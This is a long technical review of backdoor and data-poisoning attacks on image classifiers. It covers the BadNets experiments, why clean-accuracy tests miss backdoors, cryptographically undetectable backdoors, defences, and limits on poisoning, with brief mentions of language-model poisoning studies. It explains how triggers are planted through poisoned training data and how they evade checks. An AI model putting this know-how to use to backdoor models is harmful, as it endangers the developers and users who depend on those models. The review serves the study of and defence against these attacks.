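# Backdoor attacks on vision models as a practical threat

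## What a backdoor is and why it is thought practical

A backdoor in an image classifier is hidden behaviour that someone has deliberately put into the model and that appears only when a picture contains a particular pattern. In the usual example, a backdoored traffic-sign model classifies a bare stop sign correctly but outputs "speed limit" when the sign has a small yellow sticker on it. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built such a model in *BadNets* and tested it on a photograph of a real stop sign near their office, to which they had stuck a Post-it note. The model gave the wrong answer, as they intended. In 2019 the U.S. Army Research Office began to solicit countermeasures and launched a project named TrojAI (backdoors are also called trojans), according to Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020) in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*. The same review gives two hypothetical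 examples, a face-recognition system that takes anyone in black-framed glasses for an administrator and a skin-cancer screening model that returns whatever diagnosis the attacker has picked. How likely such attacks are outside a laboratory depends on how people make, check and use the models.

### How a classifier is made and checked

An image classifier is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights. It takes in pixel values and puts out one score for each class, and the class with the highest score is its answer. Training sets the weights. The developer collects images with correct labels, and a program adjusts the weights in small steps so as to lower the loss, a measure of the distance between the model's outputs and the labels. In symbols, training looks for

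$$\Theta^* = \arg\min_{\Theta} \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(F_\Theta(x_i), z_i\big),$$

where $F_\Theta$ is the model with weights $\Theta$, $x_i$ an image and $z_i$ its label. Nothing in the formula distinguishes a good reason for an answer from a bad one. Any regularity that links images to labels in the training set can lower the loss, including one that an attacker has put there.

A model can do well on its training images by memorising them, so developers hold some images back and measure accuracy on those. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) trained a face-recognition model on 80% of 535 ordinary photographs of ten volunteers and tested it on the rest. The held-out images resemble the training images but are new to the model, so accuracy on them is a fair measure of how the model will do in ordinary use, but it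 doesn't show how the model will treat images with a secret sticker in them.

When Gu and colleagues wrote, training a large network from scratch took weeks on many processors. Many users avoided this by starting from a pre-trained model that someone else had published. The early layers of such a network respond to edges and simple shapes, which are useful for almost any visual task, so the user keeps them. She replaces the last layer with one that has the right number of classes, then trains only the last few layers on her own images. This process, called fine-tuning, can take a few hours on a single processor. Wenger and colleagues fine-tuned networks in this way, starting with networks already trained on a large collection of faces.

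### Terms

The *trigger* is the pattern, object or image change that the attacker chooses to set off the backdoor. The simplest trigger is a patch that covers a few pixels. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2019) defines the patched image as $\tilde{s} = s \odot (1-m) + p \odot m$, where $s$ is the original image, $p$ the patch and $m$ a mask that equals 1 where the patch goes and 0 elsewhere. Other triggers are faint patterns that cover the whole image, slight warps of its geometry, or natural accessories such as glasses. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the literature along these lines. The *target class* is the answer the attacker wants the model to give, which is "speed limit" in the example above.

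An attacker wants a backdoored model to score high on two measures. *Clean accuracy* is the share of test images without the trigger that the model classifies correctly. *Attack success rate* is the share of images with the trigger for which it gives the attacker's chosen answer. Even a model without a backdoor has an attack success rate above zero. Wenger and colleagues measured about 10% on theirs, because each of the ten volunteers was the target in turn and about one photograph in ten showed the target.

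*Poisoning* means tampering with training data to change what the trained model does. Gao and colleagues describe conventional poisoning as lowering a model's overall accuracy, much as a denial-of-service attack degrades a website. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) distinguishes targeted poisoning, which makes the model misclassify one particular image, from backdoors, which work on any image that carries the trigger. An attacker who has the finished model can also create a backdoor without poisoned data by editing the weights directly.

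In *dirty-label* poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger to images of stop signs, for example, and labels them "speed limit", so anyone who looks at the images can see that the labels are wrong. In *clean-label* poisoning, every label looks right. The *poisoning rate* is the share of the training set that the attacker has altered or added, but papers calculate it differently. Wenger and colleagues divide the number of poisoned images by the number of all training images, while *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) divides it by the number of clean ones. If there is one poisoned image for every three clean ones, the rate is 25% by the first method and 33% by the second.

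An *adversarial example* requires no tampering with training. The attacker alters an input at the time of use so that the model misclassifies it. Usually the attacker computes the alteration for one image, but a *universal perturbation* is a single fixed change that makes a model misclassify many different images. Gu and colleagues liken adversarial examples to bugs in a model that nobody has sabotaged, whereas a backdoor is planted deliberately.

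### The BadNets threat model

Gu and colleagues describe a user who outsources the training of a classifier. She sends the trainer the network's design and her training set, and the trainer returns a set of weights. Because she does not fully trust the trainer, she keeps a validation set, $D_{valid}$, to herself. The model passes her acceptance test only if its accuracy on this set reaches a required level, $a^*$. That level may come from her knowledge of the field, a simpler model she trained in-house, or a service contract.

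The trainer may add images and labels, change the settings of the training algorithm, or write the weights by hand. The trainer never sees the validation set and may not change the network's design. A malicious trainer therefore can't use the easy method of adding a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the first, and must get the same effect from the weights alone.

The attack succeeds if the returned model, with weights $\Theta^{adv}$, meets two conditions:

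1. Its accuracy on the user's validation set is at least the required level: $\mathcal{A}(F_{\Theta^{adv}}, D_{valid}) \geq a^*$.
2. For every input $x$ that carries the trigger, its output is the attacker's choice $l(x)$, and this differs from the output of an honestly trained model: $\arg\max F_{\Theta^{adv}}(x) = l(x) \neq \arg\max F_{\Theta^*}(x)$.

The second condition covers more than the stop-sign case, since $l$ may assign different wrong answers to different inputs, and Gu and colleagues also count attacks that aim for any wrong answer. Read literally, it requires the attack to succeed on every triggered image, which is more than experiments achieve. With one fixed target class, it also cannot hold for images that already belong to that class. If the target is "speed limit", for example, that is the correct label for a speed-limit sign with a sticker on it. In practice, researchers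 report an attack success rate instead.

The first condition has become stricter over time. *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (2023) requires a backdoored model to match the clean accuracy of a model with comparable clean training data, which is a higher bar than $a^*$ when the user has set a low accuracy requirement. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) still uses both conditions, defining a successful attack as one that raises the attack success rate while preserving performance on clean data.

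Poisoning is the main way to meet both conditions. The attacker adds images with the trigger and the chosen label to the training set and then trains more or less as usual. Wenger and colleagues write the resulting loss as a sum of two parts, one over the clean images $(x_i, y_i)$ and one over the poisoned images $x'_j$ with target label $y_t$:

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_i l(\theta, x_i, y_i) + \sum_j l(\theta, x'_j, y_t).$$

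The sum is small only if the model predicts the assigned labels for both groups. The second part is easy to lower. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) explains that this is because the content of a mislabelled image contradicts its label, so only the trigger connects the image to the label, and a conspicuous patch is easy to learn.

Gu and colleagues also consider a user who downloads a pre-trained model from a public repository and fine-tunes it. The attacker doesn't control this last stage of training, so the conditions for a successful attack are looser. The fine-tuned model must be accurate on the new task and must answer triggered inputs differently from a model fine-tuned from a clean one, but the attacker no longer has to choose the wrong answer. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) describes an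 even weaker attacker, who can slip a few samples into the training set but has no direct access to the learning system.

### The argument in five claims

Meeting the two conditions does not by itself make a model a threat, so the argument that backdoors are a practical danger needs five further claims.

1. Users accept models on clean accuracy.
2. One model can be accurate and backdoored at once.
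3. Someone untrusted can reach the training pipeline, which includes the data, labels, code, computing service, starting weights and delivery.
4. The attacker can show the trigger to the deployed system.
5. The victim will not find the backdoor first.

Gu and colleagues assume the first claim by describing a user who runs one check and then deploys the model. They use this assumption to distinguish their attack from earlier work by Shen and colleagues on collaborative training, where an attacker who poisoned 10% of the data could make the model misclassify a target class 99% of the time. They argue that a validation set would expose that damage, so such a model would be unlikely to reach production. Saha and colleagues reason in the same way. This argument explains why an attacker would try to preserve clean accuracy, but it does not show that real users check only clean accuracy. If they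 do, and if a model can be accurate and still contain a backdoor (claim 2), then the acceptance test offers no protection.

Gao and colleagues list six ways an attacker can gain access to a model's pipeline: shared code libraries, outsourced training, pre-trained models, data collection, collaborative learning among many parties, and tampering after deployment. They think poisoning code requires the least from the attacker and could reach the most victims. Goldblum and colleagues observe that ordinary computer security tries to keep outsiders away, whereas people who build datasets often let them in by collecting images from anonymous sources on the web. *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025) describes attackers with such access as common in large-scale data collection and outsourced training. *Contributor-Aware Defenses Against Adversarial Backdoor Attacks* (2022) disagrees, arguing that the usual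 threat models give attackers unrealistic powers, both during training and when the model is used, and wrongly assume that defenders have no control over how the data was collected. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* concedes that getting samples into a curated dataset may be difficult, and targets uncurated data to make the attack more practical.

The fourth claim is easy to overlook because in most experiments software pastes the trigger into an image file. Wenger and colleagues point out that a real attacker would need access to the victim's image-processing system while it runs to do this, which they consider a strong assumption. They propose a trigger that a person can wear instead. *Contributor-Aware Defenses Against Adversarial Backdoor Attacks* similarly objects to triggers that spread a precise pattern over the entire image, because the sensors in the systems most worth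 attacking cannot add such a pattern. Saha and colleagues also consider it more important that an attacker can set off the trigger than that the trigger is invisible.

Claim 5 covers every way of finding a backdoor other than the acceptance test. A victim might look through the training images, search the model for a trigger, or screen inputs as they arrive. Saha and colleagues consider the original BadNets method not very practical because a person who inspects the data can spot the wrong labels or the trigger. A victim may also remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldblum and colleagues report that fine-tuning all the layers of a pre-trained model virtually eliminates the basic kind. In 2020 Gao and colleagues judged that defences were far behind attacks. Five years later Abbasi and colleagues gave a more mixed account, in which many older tools work against a reusable patch but are less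 effective against triggers that change from image to image and against direct tampering with weights.

The argument requires all five claims to hold for the same attack, and this is its weakest point. A faint pattern across the whole picture may escape a human inspector but be impossible to put in front of a camera. A sticker is easy to put there, but the older tools handle that kind of trigger best. The two BadNets conditions are easiest to meet with full control of training, but presumably far fewer people have that control than can post a picture on the web.

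### The comparison with adversarial examples, and the evidence

Backdoors are also said to be more practical than adversarial examples, mostly because of advantages at inference time. Gao and colleagues note that the attacker can pick any convenient trigger, that the same trigger works on any input, and that it is more robust to changes in viewpoint and lighting. They add that universal perturbations are also reusable but usually succeed much less often, especially when the attacker wants a particular output. Goldblum and colleagues stress that one trigger can work on any model trained on the poisoned data. Gu and colleagues thought that a freely chosen sticker could be less noticeable than a computed one. They also expected backdoors to remain possible even if adversarial examples were eliminated, because networks normally treat inputs with certain properties differently. Saha and colleagues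 call backdoors "more practical", but they are comparing them with poisoning that lowers clean accuracy.

These claims need different kinds of evidence. One good laboratory example is enough to establish that a model can be both accurate and backdoored, and theory can establish how far tests on clean images could ever rule out a backdoor. Theory can also show what users risk by relying on clean accuracy, but surveys of practitioners are needed to find out whether they do rely on it. Audits of datasets, model repositories and training services help show who could reach the pipeline, and incident records help show whether anyone has used the opportunity. Trials with real objects and cameras are needed to test whether an attacker can show the trigger to a deployed system, because a pattern pasted into a file by software isn't affected by distance, glare or a bad angle. Tests of defences and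 scanners help show whether the victim would find the backdoor before the attacker uses it, and they are most informative when the attacker knows the defence and has adapted to it. Comparing backdoors with adversarial examples requires experiments that run both attacks on the same task and record what each attacker needed access to beforehand.

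## What theory says about testing on clean images

In BadNets, the user's acceptance test estimates only the model's average accuracy on images like hers. If the trigger almost never occurs in such images, the model's predictions on triggered images barely affect that average, so a backdoored model can score as well as one without a backdoor.

Suppose that something close enough to the trigger to set it off turns up by chance in one ordinary image out of 100,000, and that she tests the model on 10,000 images. The probability that her test set contains no such image is

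$$(1 - 10^{-5})^{10{,}000} \approx e^{-0.1} \approx 0.90.$$

If the set does contain a triggered image and the model gets it wrong, her accuracy figure falls by 0.01 percentage points, which is much less than the variation from chance. For a model with a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error on 10,000 images is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1 / 10{,}000} = 0.003$, or 0.3 points. The triggered image would also be only one of about 1,000 that the model gets wrong, so she would have little reason to examine it closely. To have a 95% chance of including at least one triggered image, she would need about 300,000 test images, and a model without a backdoor but with the same accuracy would misclassify about 30,000 of them. The assumed frequency is probably too high, since the attacker can choose a rarer trigger.

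Testing on clean images detects crude sabotage. A hidden rule that changed 5% of the model's answers on ordinary images from right to wrong would lower accuracy by 5 points, and a tester who knew what accuracy to expect would notice. A rule that did this to one image in 200 would lower accuracy by half a point, which is within two standard errors.

The same gap exists outside vision. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, describe a bank that outsources the training of a loan classifier and tests it on held-out applications. This confirms the classifier's accuracy but will miss wrong answers on rare inputs. A dishonest provider could then sell customers a way to guarantee approval by making a tiny change to their application, such as altering the last digits of the loan amount.

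She might try to find the trigger by pasting patches onto her images and checking the network's answers. Trying every possible patch would take too long, even for a small patch at a known position. A 3 by 3 colour patch has nine pixels, each with three 8-bit colour values, so there are $2^{9 \times 3 \times 8} = 2^{216}$ possible patches, or about $10^{65}$. At a billion guesses per second, trying them all would take more than $10^{48}$ years. This count overstates the attacker's safety, because a network that responds to one patch usually responds to similar ones too, and a sticker seen through a camera never produces exactly the same pixels twice. If she has the weights, she can also calculate which pixel changes raise the score of a given class and follow them instead of guessing blindly, as practical scanners do.

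### Room for a second rule

A model can pass a test on clean images and still contain a backdoor only if one set of weights can hold both the ordinary classifier and a rule for the trigger. Gu and colleagues imagine these as two separate networks, a classifier and a trigger detector, joined by a layer that passes on the classifier's answer unless the detector detects the trigger. But the BadNets attacker has to fit both into the one network the user specified.

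A detector needs very little space. Take a black-and-white 3 by 3 patch at a fixed position, and write white as $+1$ and black as $-1$. Let $p_i$ be the nine values of the patch and $x_i$ the pixels at that position in the image. A single neuron can compute

$$d(x) = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_{i=1}^{9} p_i x_i - 8\Big).$$

If all nine pixels match, the sum is 9 and $d(x) = 1$. If even one pixel is wrong, the sum is at most 7 and $d(x) = 0$. The last layer then adds a large multiple of $d(x)$ to the score of the target class, so that class wins when the patch is present. Without the patch, the neuron adds nothing and the network scores the image exactly as before. A network with many thousands of neurons can presumably use one as the detector, and one in each later layer to carry its value forward, without losing much accuracy.

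This shows that suitable weights exist. An attacker who can only add images to a training set also needs ordinary training to produce them.

### Why training picks up the trigger

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, study this question in a model simple enough to solve exactly. Their data consist of two classes, each a Gaussian cloud of points, with centres at $+\mu$ and $-\mu$. The attacker takes a fraction $\pi$ of the points in one class, shifts them by $\alpha v$, and gives them the label of the other class. Here $v$ is the direction of the trigger and $\alpha$ its strength, which stands for how visible it is. Since $\pi$ counts only one of two equal classes, the poisoning rate for the whole training set is $\pi/2$. The classifier is a single neuron,

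$$f(x) = w^\top x + \tfrac{\beta}{2}(u^\top x)^2 + c,$$

fitted by least squares, and its answer is the sign of $f(x)$. The squared term lets the neuron respond strongly to points that lie far out along the direction $u$.

Poisoning barely changes clean accuracy. Without poison, clean accuracy is $\Phi(S)$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function and $S$ is the distance from each class centre to the midpoint, in units of the noise. With a poisoning rate of $\pi$, it is $\Phi(S) + O(\pi^2)$. The poisoned points shift the boundary by an amount proportional to $\pi$, but to first order this lowers accuracy on one clean class as much as it raises accuracy on the other, so the effects cancel in the average. If $\pi$ is 0.01, $\pi^2$ is 0.0001, and unless the constant in front of it is large, a test on 10,000 images can't distinguish the loss from sampling error.

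How strong a trigger the attacker needs depends on whether the neuron can adapt to the data. Seddik and Seddik first switch off the squared term, which leaves a linear classifier. Poisoning tilts its weights towards the trigger by an amount proportional to $\pi\alpha$. The trigger moves a test point by $\alpha$ in the same direction, so the push across the boundary is proportional to $\pi\alpha^2$. To keep the push constant as $\pi$ shrinks, the attacker must raise $\alpha$ in proportion to $\pi^{-1/2}$. With the squared term switched on and $u$ lined up with the trigger, training gives the term a weight $\beta$ proportional to $\pi\alpha^2$, and the term grows as $\alpha^2$ on triggered points. The push is then proportional to $\pi\alpha^4$, so the required strength grows only as $\pi^{-1/4}$. With a hundredth of the poisoned points, the attacker needs a trigger ten times as strong against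 the linear classifier, and about three times as strong against the neuron that has learned a suitable feature.

At $\pi = 0$ the weight $\beta$ is zero, so the poison alone creates the detector. Goldblum and colleagues explain that only the trigger connects a mislabelled image to its label, and this result adds a mechanism to their explanation. In both cases, the model still classifies some triggered points correctly, however strong the trigger is. When $S = 1.5$ and the poison fraction is very small, this happens for about 1.5% of triggered points.

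These results hold for Gaussian noise, unlimited training data, a trigger unrelated to the difference between the classes, and a direction $u$ that Seddik and Seddik set by hand. When they trained $u$ as well, it still lined up fairly well with the trigger, with an overlap between 0.64 and 0.95 of the maximum. They checked the theory on image data only indirectly, by taking pairs of classes from three standard image collections, such as handwritten 3s and 8s, fitting Gaussian clouds to the images, and drawing 10,000 training points from the clouds. On the digits, with $\pi = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 1$, the attack success rate was 97% with the squared term and 15% without it. But the two classifiers also differed in clean accuracy, 97% against 85%, whereas the theory predicts the same figure for both, so something other than the trigger mechanism also affected the results. The fitted curves begin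 at $\pi = 0.01$, so they do not test the very small fractions for which the scaling laws matter most. Seddik and Seddik also trained a neural network with frozen and with adaptable features, and the adaptable version needed a weaker trigger at every poison fraction they tried.

They connect their result to a finding by Souly and colleagues (2025) that the number of poisoned documents needed to backdoor a language model hardly grows with the size of the model's training corpus. The connection is loose because, under the $\pi^{-1/4}$ law, an attacker with a fixed number of poisoned samples still needs a stronger trigger as the corpus grows, though the required strength grows more slowly than under the linear law.

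### Undetectable backdoors

Goldwasser and colleagues ask how well a user could detect a backdoor with more sophisticated tests than sampling ordinary images. They compare an honest training algorithm with a malicious one that returns a classifier together with a secret key. An attacker with the key can flip the classifier's answer on any input by changing the input slightly. They call the backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the malicious algorithm's classifiers from honest ones with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

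Undetectability has a black-box and a white-box definition. In the black-box version, the tester can submit any inputs and see the model's answers but cannot look inside the model. In the white-box version, she also has the weights and the training data. White-box undetectability is the stronger guarantee because a tester with the weights can still run every black-box check (*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, 2026).

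For the black-box version, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can backdoor any classifier. The proof uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can forge one in reasonable time. The attacker adds a signature check that runs in parallel with the classifier and treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, which hardly ever happens by accident, the check overrides the classifier and gives the attacker's answer. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

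The construction resembles the pair of networks in Gu and colleagues' illustration, with a detector that only the attacker can set off. It is stronger than a sticker, which anyone can copy from a photograph, in that even someone who has seen many signed inputs cannot sign a new one. However, Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the signature check from a person who reads the model's code. They show that some signature checks fit into a network four layers deep, so the backdoor need not make a deep network any deeper, but the extra part would still change the network design that the user in BadNets has fixed. The signature must also reach the model with every bit intact. In an image it would probably sit in the lowest bits of some pixel values, which suits an attacker who uploads files better than one who holds something up to a camera. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that error-correcting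 codes could make it less fragile.

For the white-box version they have proofs for only two kinds of small network. One is a network of random Fourier features, which computes

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sgn}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\Big).$$

An honest trainer draws the vectors $g_i$ at random from a Gaussian distribution and trains only the output weights $w_i$. The attacker draws the $g_i$ from a distribution that looks Gaussian but has a faint periodic pattern along one secret direction. She can then add a vector based on that direction to any input to flip the sign of every cosine, and therefore of the sum. A tester would have to solve the Continuous Learning With Errors problem to tell the two distributions apart. Earlier work showed that this is as hard as finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices, a problem cryptographers already rely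 on for protection against quantum computers. The other network has one hidden layer of random rectified linear units, which turn negative values into zero. Its proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can find a planted cluster of fully connected nodes in a random graph.

In both cases the attacker tampers only with the random numbers. She can train on exactly the data the user supplied, with the algorithm the user asked for, and could even prove that she did, so the user would also have to certify the source of the random numbers. But the attacker adds the same vector to every input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract to find the vector and use the backdoor too.

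Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, raise the more serious objection that Goldwasser and colleagues did not analyse whether an outsider could do equally well without the key. Bogdanov and colleagues say that an outsider can efficiently do better in the Fourier construction. If they are right, the key gives the attacker no advantage over a good search for adversarial examples. Goldwasser and colleagues claimed in 2022 that their backdoor needs far smaller changes to the input than natural adversarial examples do, so the two papers disagree about how useful the backdoor is, though not about whether anyone can detect it.

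Bogdanov and colleagues construct a backdoor for deep networks in which the key does give a provable advantage. The construction requires a first layer of frozen random numbers that compresses the input, later layers that don't magnify or shrink differences too much, and whole-number inputs. Even a tester with unlimited computing time can tell the backdoored model from one without a backdoor only with a small advantage, roughly $\sqrt{m/n}$ when the first layer compresses $n$ numbers into $m$. Unlike the backdoor in the stop-sign example, this one lets the attacker turn any input into a distant one that gets almost the same output. She could use it to disguise an image without changing its classification, but she could not use it directly to send every triggered image to a target class.

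The closest result to practical vision models is in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), where Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues claim white-box undetectability for pre-trained image classifiers, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. They prove that the backdoored model is hard to distinguish from a copy of the clean model with random noise added to its weights, assuming that sparse patterns are hard to find in noisy data. In their experiments on collections of small images, clean accuracy fell by 1.5 to 8.5 points. This fits poorly with the guarantee, because if the noisy copy classifies images as the original does, as they argue, a user who knew the original's accuracy could detect a loss of several points with the ordinary acceptance test. None of these papers reports such a backdoor in a deployed vision model, and Goldwasser and colleagues describe their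 white-box result as a proof of concept.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to remove it. Training the delivered model a little further is the obvious method, but the 2022 paper shows that it can fail completely. An attacker can rewrite any network as one of similar size that gives the same answers and that gradient descent, the usual training method, doesn't change. The paper leaves open whether its white-box backdoors can survive further training. It also analyses a defence that averages the model's answers over noisy copies of the input. This works if the noise is much larger than the change the attacker makes, but too much noise ruins the classifier, so the user has to know roughly how large that change is.

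Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, take a different approach, which they compare to washing one's hands without checking for germs. They start from an old method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program $P$ adds numbers modulo $n$ but is wrong on 15% of inputs. To find $x + y$, the user picks a random number $u$, asks $P$ for $x + u$ and $y - u$, and then asks it to add the two results. Each question is about random numbers, so the chance that at least one of the three answers is wrong is at most about 45%. She repeats this with fresh random numbers and takes the majority answer. Sabotaging $P$ on the particular pair $(x, y)$ makes no difference, because she hardly ever asks about that pair.

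They apply the same idea to a model that predicts a number from $n$ input values, where the true answer is close to a linear function of the inputs. To get a prediction for an input $x^*$, the defender picks two random points on a line with $x^*$, chosen so that each one alone looks like an ordinary random input. She runs the model on both, extrapolates linearly from the two outputs to $x^*$, and takes the median over many repetitions. The defence doesn't need access to the weights, only a model that is accurate on average, which she can establish by testing it on random samples. Here the acceptance test does contribute to security, because the defence turns good average accuracy into a good answer on the input the attacker chose.

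The proofs cover only tasks whose true answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a function with a few dominant Fourier coefficients, a class that includes shallow decision trees. Nobody knows a comparable rule for deriving a stop sign's correct label from the labels of random other photographs. The basic linear method also requires the model's error on most inputs to be about $20n$ times smaller than the error the user will accept, where $n$ is the number of input values. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 input values, so the factor would be about 60,000. The authors call their results preliminary evidence that such methods could one day work for real models.

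### What poisoned data can install

In each of the cryptographic constructions, the attacker writes part of the model, edits its weights, or supplies its random numbers. Someone who only adds images to a training set can do none of these things. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues thought that poisoning would probably not meet their definition of undetectable, because existing defences can detect the statistical traces it leaves.

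Kaneko (2026) proves a related limit in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. It applies to an attacker who wants a model to react to inputs that satisfy a secret rule, and who can only label training examples according to that rule. If training succeeds, the training program has learned the rule from those examples, so a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same program and get a model that recognises triggers about as well as the attacker's does. If the rule is too hard for any efficient program to learn, as a signature check is meant to be, training on labels cannot install it. Such a rule can get into a model only by another route, such as direct editing of the weights.

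Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. One rule depended on whether the number at a single secret position was at least 512. After 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models separated new triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85% to 93%. For another rule, which combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, both sides' models stayed at about 50%, which is chance, although the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples. The proof doesn't depend on the type of network, so it applies to image classifiers, but Kaneko ran no experiments on them.

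The result covers dirty-label poisoning, in which the secret rule enters only through the labels, but not attacks that optimise the poisoned images themselves, as some clean-label attacks do. It concerns rebuilding the trigger rule, not detecting or removing a backdoor. The defender must also already have a representative collection of triggered inputs, for example from an investigation after an attack. The BadNets user has only clean images when she decides whether to accept the model, so she cannot use Kaneko's method at that point.

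## Experiments on planting a trigger without losing accuracy

Kaneko's proof implies that poisoned labels can install only rules that ordinary training can learn. "A yellow sticker means speed limit" is very easy to learn, so the proof does not rule out the basic attack. Experiments are needed to determine how many poisoned images the attack requires and how much it lowers accuracy on clean images.

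### Poisoning step by step

Suppose a developer has 50,000 images in ten classes, and an attacker wants the trained model to classify every image with a small white square in one corner as "airplane". The attacker copies 500 images from the other classes, pastes the square into each copy, labels the copies "airplane" and adds them to the training set. The developer then trains the model as usual.

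Training works through the images in small random batches and adjusts the weights after each one. If $\rho$ is the poisoning rate, the average loss over the whole set is

$$L(\theta) = (1-\rho)\,\bar{\ell}_{\text{clean}}(\theta) + \rho\,\bar{\ell}_{\text{trigger}}(\theta),$$

where the first average covers the clean images with their true labels and the second covers the triggered images with the label "airplane". This is the two-part loss of Wenger and colleagues with the shares written out.

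Triggered images can account for a large share of the training loss even when they make up only 1% of the training data. The usual loss for one image is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the assigned label. Partway through training, the model might give a typical clean image's label a probability of 0.95, for a loss of 0.05, and a triggered image's label a probability of 0.01, for a loss of 4.6. In a batch of 99 clean images and one triggered image, the triggered image would then account for nearly half of the total loss.

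All 500 copies contain the same square, so a training step that links the square to "airplane" lowers this loss on all of them at once. The same step barely raises the loss on the clean images, which have no square. The model could also lower the loss on the 500 copies by memorising them one by one.

To measure the attack success rate, a researcher pastes the square into test images from the other nine classes and counts how many the model classifies as "airplane".

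### BadNets on handwritten digits

Gu and colleagues began with MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Their baseline model, trained without a backdoor, had two convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, and it classified 99.5% of test digits correctly. They used two triggers, a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner and a small pattern of bright pixels in the same place. They checked that this corner is always dark in the original images, so no ordinary digit could set off the backdoor.

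In the single-target attack, the model had to read one triggered digit as another particular digit. BadNets tested all 90 such pairs with the single-pixel trigger. Clean error was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than the honest model's, and for some pairs it was slightly lower. At most 0.09% of triggered images did not get the attacker's label. A harder version required the model to read each triggered digit as the next one up, so it still had to recognise the digit before giving the wrong answer. Clean error was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for the honest model, and 0.56% of triggered images did not get the attacker's label.

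The network therefore both classified images and detected the trigger without any change to its design. Some filters in its first layer responded specifically to the trigger, much like the single-neuron detector described in the previous section.

This attacker had advantages that someone who only contributes data would lack. For some pairs, Gu and colleagues had to change the step size or batch size before training would converge, which only the trainer can do. They also poisoned a large share of the training set. They report that the attack succeeded with "only" 10% of the set poisoned, and that raising the share further lowered the error on triggered images but raised it on clean ones.

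### BadNets on traffic signs

The traffic-sign experiment used 8,612 images of American roads. The model had to find each sign in the scene and classify it as a stop sign, a speed-limit sign or a warning sign. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. Software pasted them onto the lower part of the sign and scaled them to fit, but did not tilt them to match the angle of the sign. These are the results, in per cent, for the attack that turns stop signs into speed limits:

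| Test images | Honest model | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean stop signs, correct | 89.7 | 87.8 | 88.4 | 89.9 |
| Clean speed-limit signs, correct | 88.3 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
| Clean warning signs, correct | 91.0 | 93.3 | 91.4 | 93.1 |
| All clean signs, correct | 90.0 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 90.2 |
| Triggered stop signs read as speed limits | – | 90.3 | 94.2 | 93.7 |

Gu and colleagues conclude that all three models would pass a validation test. That is reasonable for overall accuracy, at least if the user's required accuracy is a few points below 90%. But in the bomb model, accuracy on speed-limit signs fell by 12 points, from 88.3% to 76.3%. The overall figures are not simple means of the three classes. All four are consistent with speed-limit signs making up about 22% of the test images, in which case a 12-point loss in that class lowers overall accuracy by less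 than 3 points.

A user who had set a minimum accuracy for each class might have rejected the bomb model. She would have needed to know how accurately an honestly trained model classifies speed-limit signs. She would also have needed enough of these signs to test, since the standard error with 100 signs is about 4 percentage points. But the attacker can run the same check before delivery and send the flower model instead. Its overall accuracy is slightly higher than the honestly trained model's, and its accuracy on speed-limit signs is only 3.6 points lower.

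Gu and colleagues also trained a model to give any wrong answer when a sign has the yellow square on it. It classified 1.3% of these signs correctly. A model trained without the backdoor was 90.0% accurate on clean signs but 82.0% accurate on signs with the square, so covering part of a sign does some damage by itself. The backdoored model was 86.4% accurate on clean signs, a drop of 3.6 points, which is more than the "marginal" loss they describe.

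All of these triggered test images were edited in software. Gu and colleagues also tested their photograph of the real stop sign with the Post-it note, which the model classified as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. This shows that a real sticker can set off a backdoor trained on digitally pasted ones. However, a single photograph doesn't give a success rate, and only later trials with real objects varied the distance, angle and light.

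### From American to Swedish signs

In the last BadNets experiment, a user downloads the American model and adapts it to Swedish signs, which come in five categories. She keeps the convolutional layers unchanged and retrains the three fully connected layers from scratch on clean Swedish images. Gu and colleagues compared the result with a Swedish model derived in the same way from an American model without a backdoor.

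The Swedish model without the backdoor correctly classified 72.7% of clean signs and 70.2% of triggered signs. The model that inherited the backdoor correctly classified 74.9% and 61.6%, respectively. The inherited backdoor still had an effect, but a weak one. Accuracy on triggered signs was 8.6 points lower than in the model without the backdoor, and most of those signs were still classified correctly.

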